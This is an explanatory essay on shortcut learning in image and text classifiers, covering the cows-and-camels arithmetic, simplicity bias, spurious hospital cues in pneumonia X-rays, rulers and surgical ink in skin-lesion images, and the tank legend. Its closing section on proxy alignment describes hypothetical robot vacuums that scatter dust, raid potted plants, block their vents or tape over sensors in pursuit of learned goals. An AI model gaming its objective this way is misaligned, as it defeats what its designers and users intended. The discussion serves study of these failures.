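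Geirhos and colleagues call a spurious correlation in the data a *shortcut opportunity*. If a model learns a rule that relies on that correlation, the rule is a shortcut. Many shortcuts arise this way, but some, like texture bias, come from relying too exclusively on a legitimate feature.

### When the background is the better evidence

The best rule for the training photographs may use the background, as with the cows half hidden behind a fence. It may even follow the background when the animal's shape indicates the other label. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, but some of the animals are hard to see, so that shape indicates the right label in 90% of the photographs and background in 95%. Suppose also that, for a given animal, the two clues go wrong independently.

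The convenient way to combine such clues is to convert each probability *p* into *log-odds*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because the log-odds of independent clues add up:

shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

If both clues indicate a cow, the total is 5.14, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%. If the shape indicates a cow and the background a camel, the background outweighs the shape by about 0.75, so the best guess is "camel", with a probability of about 68%. The background outweighs the shape whenever the two conflict, so the statistically best rule always picks the animal the background indicates and uses the shape only to adjust its confidence.

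This rule scores 95% on photographs like those in training. On photographs that show each animal equally often on grass and on sand, it scores 50%, while a rule that used shape alone would still score 90%. The rule is a shortcut by the definition above, even though nothing went wrong in training. More photographs of the same kind, or a better training algorithm, would only bring a model closer to this rule.

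More evidence about the animal could change the best rule. Suppose the model can also use the hide, which indicates the right label 80% of the time, independently of the other clues. The hide adds ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39, which brings the total for shape and hide to 3.58, more than the background's 2.94. When the shape and hide both indicate a cow, "cow" is now the best answer even on sand, with a probability of about 0.65.

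### When the model prefers it anyway

The arithmetic can't explain why models in several experiments used a feature more than the evidence warranted. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature is very simple if one straight cut separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in bands, so that the boundary has to bend back and forth.

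In one of their experiments, each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half and a small photograph in the bottom half. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image-recognition networks learned the task with 100% accuracy. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time so that it no longer predicted the label. When they shuffled the digits, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling the vehicles had no effect, even though one of the four architectures could identify them with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

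A preference for simple features can also lower a network's score on the ordinary test. The researchers trained small networks on artificial data with one simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy and many complex features that could each give 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed it, the same kind of network learned the complex features and scored 100%. Combining several networks or training on deliberately altered inputs did not eliminate the bias.

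The stacked images of digits and trucks are very different from farm photographs, and that paper only hypothesizes that real spurious features tend to be simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers used such half-artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. It rigorously defines simplicity bias for networks with a single layer of units between input and output, and shows that it occurs in them. What counts as simple also depends on the network. To learn position in the stars and moons example, a network has to combine vertical and horizontal position, because neither predicts the label by itself. This rule doesn't look especially simple, but the fully connected network learned it.

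Hermann and colleagues separate two properties that the word "simple" tends to conflate. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In their artificial datasets, they could adjust each property separately. They also calculated how much the statistically best classifier would rely on each feature, and counted only reliance beyond that as bias. This baseline is needed because some reliance on the background may be statistically justified, as with the cows and camels.

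In one of their settings, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut feature 85%, but the shortcut feature's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut feature more than the best classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed relatively little bias. They also proved that a common nonlinear unit biases a simplified model of a very wide network with one hidden layer towards the more available of two equally predictive features. The corresponding linear network has no such bias.

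In images, a feature's availability may depend partly on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and found that a network favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water, their network was far more sensitive to the background than the best classifier would be, even when the bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time. The network did better on birds in the wrong habitat when the researchers enlarged the bird, cut away patches of the background or removed the background's colour. The grass behind a cow may have the same advantage, since it often fills more of the picture than the cow does.

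### How a perfect feature can lose

The training method can itself favour a shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this with a linear model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained the model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number always equalled the label, which was 1 or −1. They set another, the shortcut, to match the label in 90% of examples, then multiplied it by ten. The other 298 were random noise.

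A model that used only the perfect feature would have made no mistakes anywhere. The trained model scored 100% on the training data but less than 40% on a test in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not help.

The cause is the loss function. The model's output is a number *f*, and its sign is the answer. Multiplying *f* by the label *y* gives the *margin*, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The usual loss for classification, *cross-entropy*, is then

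loss = ln(1 + e^(−*yf*)).

At a margin of 1 the loss is about 0.31, and at a margin of 5 about 0.007, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps increasing the weights even after every answer is right. Earlier theory shows that, for a linear model on data it can classify perfectly, the relative sizes of the weights approach those of the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all solutions that give every example a margin of at least 1.

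Because the researchers multiplied the shortcut by ten, a weight of 0.1 on it produces as much margin as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 training examples, but the model can correct these by putting weight on noise that happens to distinguish them. Puli and colleagues prove that a sufficiently magnified shortcut gets more influence than the perfect feature if the exceptions are few enough and the noise has enough dimensions.

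The same model therefore shows both shortcut learning and overfitting. It uses the shortcut for most training examples and memorises the exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* associates this pattern with models that have more parameters than they need, but this model had only 300 weights for 1,000 examples.

Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that penalise margins that are too large as well as too small. These losses discourage rules based on the shortcut, which give larger margins where the shortcut is right, while a rule based on the perfect feature can give every example the same margin. This reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks without anyone having to label the shortcut in the training data.

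These experiments don't add up to a single theory. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found that networks chose the simple feature even when using all the features would have given a *larger* margin, whereas Puli and colleagues blame shortcuts on the pursuit of large margins. Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, while Puli and colleagues found a great deal, probably because their data differed. Hermann and colleagues' datasets had no spare noise that a linear model could use to memorise exceptions, while Puli and colleagues' had 298 dimensions of it. Explaining why a particular model took a shortcut still requires examining its data, architecture and loss.

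### The intended feature is often still there

A network that doesn't use a feature may still have learned to detect it. The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks normally, then replaced only this layer with one fitted on a small set of pictures in which the spurious correlation did not hold.

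On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people were men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. But average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as one would expect if the background had been useful evidence in the common kinds of picture.

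A network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land scored only 38.4% on its worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, without retraining the network, it scored 94%. The network could recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds often led it to the wrong answer. It had previously trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned about birds there.

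Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks without earlier training on pictures made of two stacked halves, one of them showing a digit, similar to those of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the other half's information almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. At 100%, the network relied completely on the digit and got every picture in its worst group wrong. Even then, a new last layer did well if the other half showed another digit or an item of clothing. It could not recover the information with high accuracy when the other half showed cars and trucks, the hardest case.

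So the networks whose answers ignored the cars and trucks may still have kept some information about them. A shortcut is a property of the whole rule that maps inputs to answers, and the same internal features can support a different rule if they are weighted differently. But retraining the last layer on repainted ImageNet pictures raised the share of shape-based answers only from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on those pictures from the start. The method also needs examples that break the correlation, so someone has to at least suspect what the correlation is.

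### Does scale help?

In 2022, when GPT-3 was a leading example of a large model, some alignment researchers argued that models would keep taking shortcuts even with bigger networks and training data drawn from much of the internet. They called the problem *causal confusion*. In their example, people who wear shorts tend to buy ice cream, but only in sunny weather, and the model can't see the weather.

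Suppose 80% of people in shorts buy ice cream when it is sunny and 10% do when it is not. In a place where half the days are sunny, someone in shorts has a 45% chance of buying ice cream. In a place where nine days in ten are sunny, the chance is 73%. A model trained on data from both places, with no way to tell them apart, learns some average of the two and is wrong in each. Collecting more data from both doesn't help. Someone who uses the model to choose actions may also end up handing out shorts to increase ice cream sales.

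Critics replied that a large model can infer the weather from clues other than shorts, such as sunscreen. They added that it has read a great many explanations of cause and effect, and that people also learn most of their science from books rather than experiments. One critic expected false patterns to drop out as models fitted more data, because the true causal structure would continue to explain all of it. The proponents answered that a model with only recorded data can guess at hidden causes but cannot check its guesses. They regarded the effect of further training as the most important open question, and Kirichenko and colleagues' result was cited in the discussion as a reason for hope.

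Later evidence suggests that the size of a model matters less than its data. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that classify a picture by finding the written description that fits it best. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The hardest test, UrbanCars, asks whether a car is an urban or a country type, and both the background and a nearby object can mislead. (One of the misleading objects is a cow.)

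| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, one misleading cue | Worst group, two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but hardly any more robust to two misleading cues at once. When Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size, the larger model scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars on average. But it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so this is weak evidence that larger size reduces accuracy there. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% for their worst groups on UrbanCars, so ImageNet accuracy would be little help in choosing among them.

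Training data made a large difference. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues credit the filtering with the whole gap. That seems too strong a conclusion from averages, since the models may have differed in other ways, but the paper's more closely matched comparisons also tended to favour filtered data.

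Much larger models than these can answer questions about pictures in words. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and looked for errors that a misleading feature could explain. In one example, an umbrella suggests rain in a picture where the sun is shining. They generated pictures with and without each suspected feature, and kept a question if accuracy was at least 30 percentage points lower with the feature for at least one of three models. This left 124 questions.

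No model scored above 37.9% on the original pictures, while random guessing would have scored 40.7%. These results make the models look worse than they are, especially GPT-4o, because the test included only questions that GPT-4o had failed. On the generated pictures with the misleading feature, the best model scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Larger models had no clear advantage here either. The 90-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 did worse than the 11-billion-parameter version on both the original and the generated pictures.

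Further training helped much more. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on other, unseen correlations. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had learned something more general than a list of features to avoid. However, its overall performance fell by 14%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts for part of its ordinary score.

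## Classifiers that read the surroundings instead of the object

In the stars-and-moons drawings and in Waterbirds, researchers planted the misleading cue. When such a cue is in the data by accident, someone first has to notice that a classifier relies on it. The best-known accounts of such discoveries vary in reliability. Some are based on careful measurements, but one describes an event that probably never happened.

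### Animals at an unfamiliar camera

Beery and colleagues open their paper with the cow on the beach as an illustration, but their experiment used camera traps. Biologists mount these cameras in one place in the wild, and each one takes a picture when something warm or moving passes. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the scene.

The task was to name the animal in a picture, choosing from 15 classes such as "coyote" and "bird". The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a standard network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested it on the same cameras' pictures from odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine of the other cameras. The network named the wrong animal 19.06% of the time at the familiar cameras and 41.04% at the new ones.

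The background was the obvious likely cause, so the researchers cropped every picture to the animal and trained again. The error rates fell to 8.14% at the familiar cameras and 19.56% at the new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new cameras was now 2.4 times the rate at familiar ones, up from 2.2 times. The background may well explain part of the failure, but it can't easily explain all of it. A cropped rectangle still contains some ground around the animal, and the cameras differed in other ways, such as whether they used infrared light or a white flash.

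More pictures from the same places hardly helped. The network's accuracy at new cameras rose from 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures to 83.4% with all of them. The overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new cameras, so a difference in that mix probably didn't cause the lower accuracy at new cameras either. But each camera had its own mix, so the scenery at a familiar camera was evidence about the animal. This correlation exists partly because animals prefer some places to others, and partly because the training pictures came from only ten places. The experiment shows that the network depended on something specific to its training cameras, but doesn't identify what that was.

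Classifiers do even worse when they are moved farther away. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region, which also has species missing from the training data. They propose using a general detector to find animals anywhere and a second model, trained on a smaller set of local pictures, to name them. The 2018 results already supported this approach, since the score for finding animals fell only from about 77% at familiar cameras to about 71% at new ones.

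### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels, which came from radiologists' reports, showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

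The researchers evaluated the networks by *AUC*, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random picture with pneumonia than to a random picture without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on pictures from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new pictures from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on pictures from Indiana.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a trivial method that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture scored 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia pictures in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the pictures without pneumonia came from NIH. When a method has only two ranks and ties count as half, its AUC is the average of those two shares, (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86.

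The trained network seems to have exploited the same difference. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. In nearly three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from NIH. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have ranked at least about 98% of those pairs correctly. It was much less accurate within either hospital, so it was probably telling the hospitals apart as well as detecting pneumonia.

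Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. A heatmap of how much each part of an X-ray contributed to the answer highlighted a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left or right. But the network didn't need the token. In a sample of NIH X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per X-ray were individually enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The heatmap came from the network trained to identify hospitals, not the one trained to detect pneumonia, so it shows that a network can identify the hospital from an X-ray, but not that the pneumonia network did so.

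The researchers got better evidence by changing the training data. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. The groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
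| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did at the two training hospitals, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. Since the groups were otherwise alike, the uneven pneumonia rates must have made the networks rely on the hospital. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the pictures there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals around 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

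Pooling the hospitals did not clearly harm the original network either. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, while a network trained on NIH alone scored 0.725 and one trained on Mount Sinai alone scored 0.756. The fall from 0.931 is therefore stronger evidence that the pooled test was misleading than that the shortcut did damage.

Hospital and pneumonia were correlated for several reasons. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its pictures were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labeling was also looser, because a picture counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The researchers then pooled the hospitals' data, producing the kind of mixture Pearson described.

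Training and testing at a single hospital might not avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test pictures came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common in the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's pictures had inverted colours.

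### A cue that works at every hospital

Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that a test at a new hospital could miss. In a *pneumothorax*, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube to drain it. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a tube, which is much easier to see than the condition itself. A network that looked for tubes could do well wherever doctors use this treatment, but it would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

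Doctors insert the drain because of the condition, so the correlation comes from medical practice rather than from a badly assembled dataset. Like texture bias, this shortcut does not rely on a clearly spurious correlation. The case is therefore hard to reconcile with *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), which lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as terms for one phenomenon.

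### Rulers and ink

Dermatologists at Stanford noticed a similar problem in a network they had helped train on nearly 130,000 pictures of skin lesions. In tests, it had classified lesions about as well as 21 dermatologists. But it was more likely to call a lesion cancerous if the picture included a ruler, as Roberto Novoa, one of the Stanford dermatologists, explained in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*. Doctors tend to measure only the lesions that worry them, according to a Daily Beast article that drew on an interview with Novoa, so pictures with rulers more often showed cancer.

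The usual reference for this story is Narla, Kuprel and colleagues' *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), which Novoa co-wrote as a short reply to two letters. The explanation is plausible, but Novoa gave no figures in either article. A higher rate of cancer diagnoses among pictures with rulers doesn't prove much either, since those lesions really were more likely to be malignant. To isolate the effect of the ruler, someone would have to photograph the same lesions with and without one.

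In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. They used images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without marks from the violet pen that surgeons use on skin. The ink raised the number of moles that the network wrongly flagged as melanomas from 17 to 58. Its *specificity*, the share of benign lesions that it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. It recognised 22 of the melanomas without ink and all 23 with it.

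Because the lesions were the same, the patients' health can't explain the difference. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the problem may have arisen because markings were more common in the melanoma pictures used for training, which would make sense if doctors tend to mark lesions they intend to remove. Comparing marked with unmarked lesions doesn't test this hypothesis.

The researchers also cropped the pictures to remove the ink. The network then flagged only three moles, compared with 17 in the unmarked pictures, so cropping must have done more than undo the effect of the ink. It may have removed other misleading details, or helped by making the lesion fill more of the picture.

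In another set of skin pictures, the cue was a colour calibration chart, which appeared beside only some of the lesions and made a network's predictions unreliable. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta and colleagues used image-editing software to insert charts into all the pictures. This largely removed the shortcut, because a chart that appears in every picture carries no information about the diagnosis.

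### Showing that a classifier depends on a cue

Winkler and colleagues also made heatmaps, which linked the false alarms to the blue markings. This agrees with their comparison of marked and unmarked lesions, but the heatmaps alone would have been weak evidence. A heatmap shows which part of a picture affected a network's answer, but not which feature in that part did. If a heatmap highlights the lung in an X-ray, the network may have responded to a pneumothorax or to the drain lying across the lung. A heatmap also usually explains only one picture, so it is a poor guide to how the network behaves in general.

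A more direct test is to change the cue, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes. If *s*(*x*) is the network's score for a picture *x*, the average effect of the cue is

effect = average of [*s*(*x* with the cue) − *s*(*x* without the cue)],

taken over many pictures. An average can hide effects in opposite directions, so it helps to count how many answers change as well.

A network may do badly on an edited picture, such as an animal against a plain grey background, simply because the picture is unusual, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. That objection doesn't apply to the grey backgrounds in Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, because the network did much better with them.

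Testing at a new site avoids artificial pictures but changes many things at once. A drop in accuracy shows either that the network relied on something that differs between the sites or that the new pictures are harder, and further experiments are needed to identify the cause. Changing the training data, as Zech and colleagues did, tests instead whether a correlation in the data makes networks rely on the cue.

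Some researchers have looked for unsuspected cues by using image generators to alter pictures of skin lesions until a classifier changed its answer, then asking physicians which medically meaningful features had changed. The five classifiers they examined relied on pigment patterns, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

### The husky in the snow

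In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because they wanted to know whether people would notice. People often describe it as a network that learned to detect snow by accident.

In one experiment, researchers chose 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of one of Google's image-recognition networks. On 60 more pictures, the classifier labeled a picture "wolf" if it had snow, or at least a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

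The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduced. LIME alters a picture in many ways, records how the classifier's answer changes, and fits a simple model to the results to estimate which patches mattered most.

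| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without them, and some students might have thought of the snow on a second look. The study is evidence about people's ability to spot a shortcut, but it is weak evidence of how often networks take one, because Ribeiro and colleagues left the classifier hardly anything else to learn.

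The same paper contains an example that was not set up deliberately. A classifier trained to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in a collection of online discussions was right on 94.0% of held-out posts. On web pages about the same two subjects, it was right only 57.3% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. The posts contained headers and authors' names that indicated the topic. When the researchers removed many of these clues and trained again, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original collection but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing between the two classifiers by their accuracy on the collection would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

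### The tanks

In an even older story, the US Army trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees. It did perfectly on photographs held back from training, but the Pentagon found it did no better than chance on new ones. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The best investigation of this story is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects many versions and finds no original source for any of them. Some versions put the tanks in sunshine instead of cloud. In others, the network learned the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. A version printed in 1992, which *Detecting Tanks* quotes, already calls the story a "legend".

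Branwen concludes that the tank incident probably never happened. The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, after a talk about a network that detected tanks. About half a century later, Fredkin recalled suggesting that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. This was only a suggestion, and according to Branwen the researchers had assembled their photographs in a way that avoided the problem.

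The husky example may also be getting distorted as it is retold. Branwen quotes a 2017 article that presents the classifier's failure as unintended, and jokes that in 25 years students will hear about ecologists who once trained a network to count wolves.

### Do newer medical models still do this?

The networks in these studies are old. Many newer medical models learn from pictures and written reports together, but drains still seem to affect their results. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a recent study in which six models that match pictures with text did better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without. This suggests but doesn't prove a shortcut, because patients with drains may also have had larger, more visible pneumothoraces.

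The same paper examined one such model, MedCLIP, by attaching 17 *linear probes* to successive parts of its image-processing network. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that uses only the signals available at one point in a network. The researchers trained the probes to detect pneumothorax in two public collections of X-rays and an enlarged heart in one of them, leaving MedCLIP itself unchanged. They found shortcut learning at different layers, and probes whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Unlike some earlier work, the study used real medical images instead of data with a deliberately planted bias. However, a probe may detect information that MedCLIP doesn't use to produce its own answers.

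Models that answer questions about medical images can take a cruder shortcut by getting the answer from the wording of the question. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the standard tests therefore overstates how much these models reason from the image. It proposes a training method that discourages a model from giving the same answer when an image is replaced by a similar-looking one with a different label, so the model has to attend to the medically relevant difference. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title.

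Transferring a radiology model from one hospital to another is also still difficult. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) attributes this to shortcuts specific to each hospital's equipment and patients, and adds that reports can make the problem worse, because the text, like the image, may carry traces of its source. The study therefore tests how much a model's features reveal about an image's source, alongside the usual measures of performance. This test relies on indirect clues in the files' metadata, which the study does not treat as the hospital's true identity.

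## What proxy alignment means

A network that recognises the hospital instead of the pneumonia still only outputs a number for each X-ray. AI alignment researchers worry more about systems that act, and they use the word *proxy* to describe a related failure. People use that word for at least three things, all of which could occur while training one robot vacuum cleaner.

"Proxy" can mean three things here. The robot's designers can't easily measure how clean a home is, so they might reward the robot for a low reading on a dust sensor. This proxy is a measurable stand-in that the designers choose. An analyst who finds that homes with dogs have dirtier carpets might use dog ownership as a proxy for dirt, meaning only that the two are correlated. A proxy can also be a goal that the robot might learn in training, such as a full dust bag, because it happened to go along with low sensor readings.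 Proxy alignment concerns this learned goal. A badly chosen sensor is a different problem, because the error is in the reward itself.

### A model that searches

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, uses the word in all three ways but is most precise about the acquired goal. It first defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

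Training is a search too, through possible settings of a model's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer* and its criterion, such as the loss or the reward, the *base objective*. The trained model may also search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. They call such a model a *mesa-optimizer*, using a Greek word as the opposite of "meta", and call its criterion for picking plans the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write only the base objective. Saying that a robot "values" sweeping means that its search ranks plans by how much sweeping they involve.

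The definition depends on what happens inside the model, so two models that behave identically can fall on different sides of it. Image classifiers do not in general run a search of this kind. A cow detector that relies on grass has learned a shortcut, but it has no mesa-objective, and so it can't be proxy-aligned. (Some later definitions of unintended goals drop the requirement of internal search.)

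The *behavioral objective* is the objective an observer would infer from a system's behavior. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. The agents clearly behaved as if they were trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that they were mostly a collection of heuristics with no coherent internal objective. Asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger had "no idea" but guessed that most were not.

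The framework also separates two ways for a system to go wrong. *Outer alignment* is the match between what the programmers want and the base objective, and *inner alignment* is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Proxy alignment is an inner alignment problem. A robot that pursues low sensor readings and gets them by taping over the sensor is aligned with its base objective, but that objective doesn't match what its programmers want, so this is an outer alignment failure.

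### Training selects behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation between the two objectives in a pair of equations:

*θ*\* = arg max over *θ* of E[*O*_base(*π*_*θ*)],

where *π*_*θ* = arg max over *π* of E[*O*_mesa(*π* | *θ*)].

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *π* for a policy, E for an average, and "arg max" for the choice that makes the quantity after it largest. The first line describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. The second describes the model, which follows the policy that does best by its own objective.

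The first line does not include *O*_mesa because the mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy it produces. Two models with different objectives but the same behaviour in training therefore get the same score. The equations idealise both searches, since real training rarely finds the best parameters and a real model may not find the best policy. Developers do select slightly on a model's internals, for example by penalising large weights, but such penalties are too coarse to select for a particular goal.

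A mesa-optimizer is *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly on possible future data. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things both earn full reward in training. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, the first agent goes to the door and the second goes to the red object.

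An agent that got lost in the new maze would show a capability failure instead. Hubinger distinguishes the two on AXRP with a similar example, in which a green arrow marks the exit of every small training maze but sits at a random spot in the larger mazes used later. The agent may be unable to solve the larger mazes. If it can solve them, it may go to the exit or to the arrow, and its performance in training doesn't show which it will do.

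### The robots and the graph

Pseudo-alignment can come about in several ways, and proxy alignment is the one that Hubinger and colleagues analyse most closely. They picture the task as a causal graph, with a node for each attribute of the task and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The base objective and the mesa-objective are both nodes. In proxy alignment, some node *X* lies upstream of both in the training environment, and both increase when *X* does. (A node counts as upstream of itself.)

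| Kind | Causal structure in training | What the robot values |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect alignment | *O*_mesa → *O*_base | Sweeping dusty floors |
| Instrumental alignment | *O*_base → *O*_mesa | Dust in the vacuum cleaner |
| General case | *O*_mesa ← *X* → *O*_base | A warm motor |

The robot that values sweeping dusty floors leaves them clean as a side effect, so it scores well. If it can later scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will, so that it can sweep again.

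The robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner does not have clean floors as a goal. It cleaned the floors in its training homes because they were the easiest source of dust. It will stop being useful when it discovers that the soil in a potted plant is an easier one.

The warm motor is an invented example of the general case. Running the suction warms the motor and cleans the carpet, but neither effect causes the other. A robot that valued warmth would run its suction to get warm, and would clean the carpet as a side effect, until it found that it could get warmer by blocking its own air vent.

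The graph's condition is easy to meet, because nearly every mesa-objective shares some cause with the base objective. A charged battery, for example, helps a robot clean and also helps it pursue almost any other goal. Proxy alignment depends on whether the plans that best serve the mesa-objective in training also happen to do well on the base objective.

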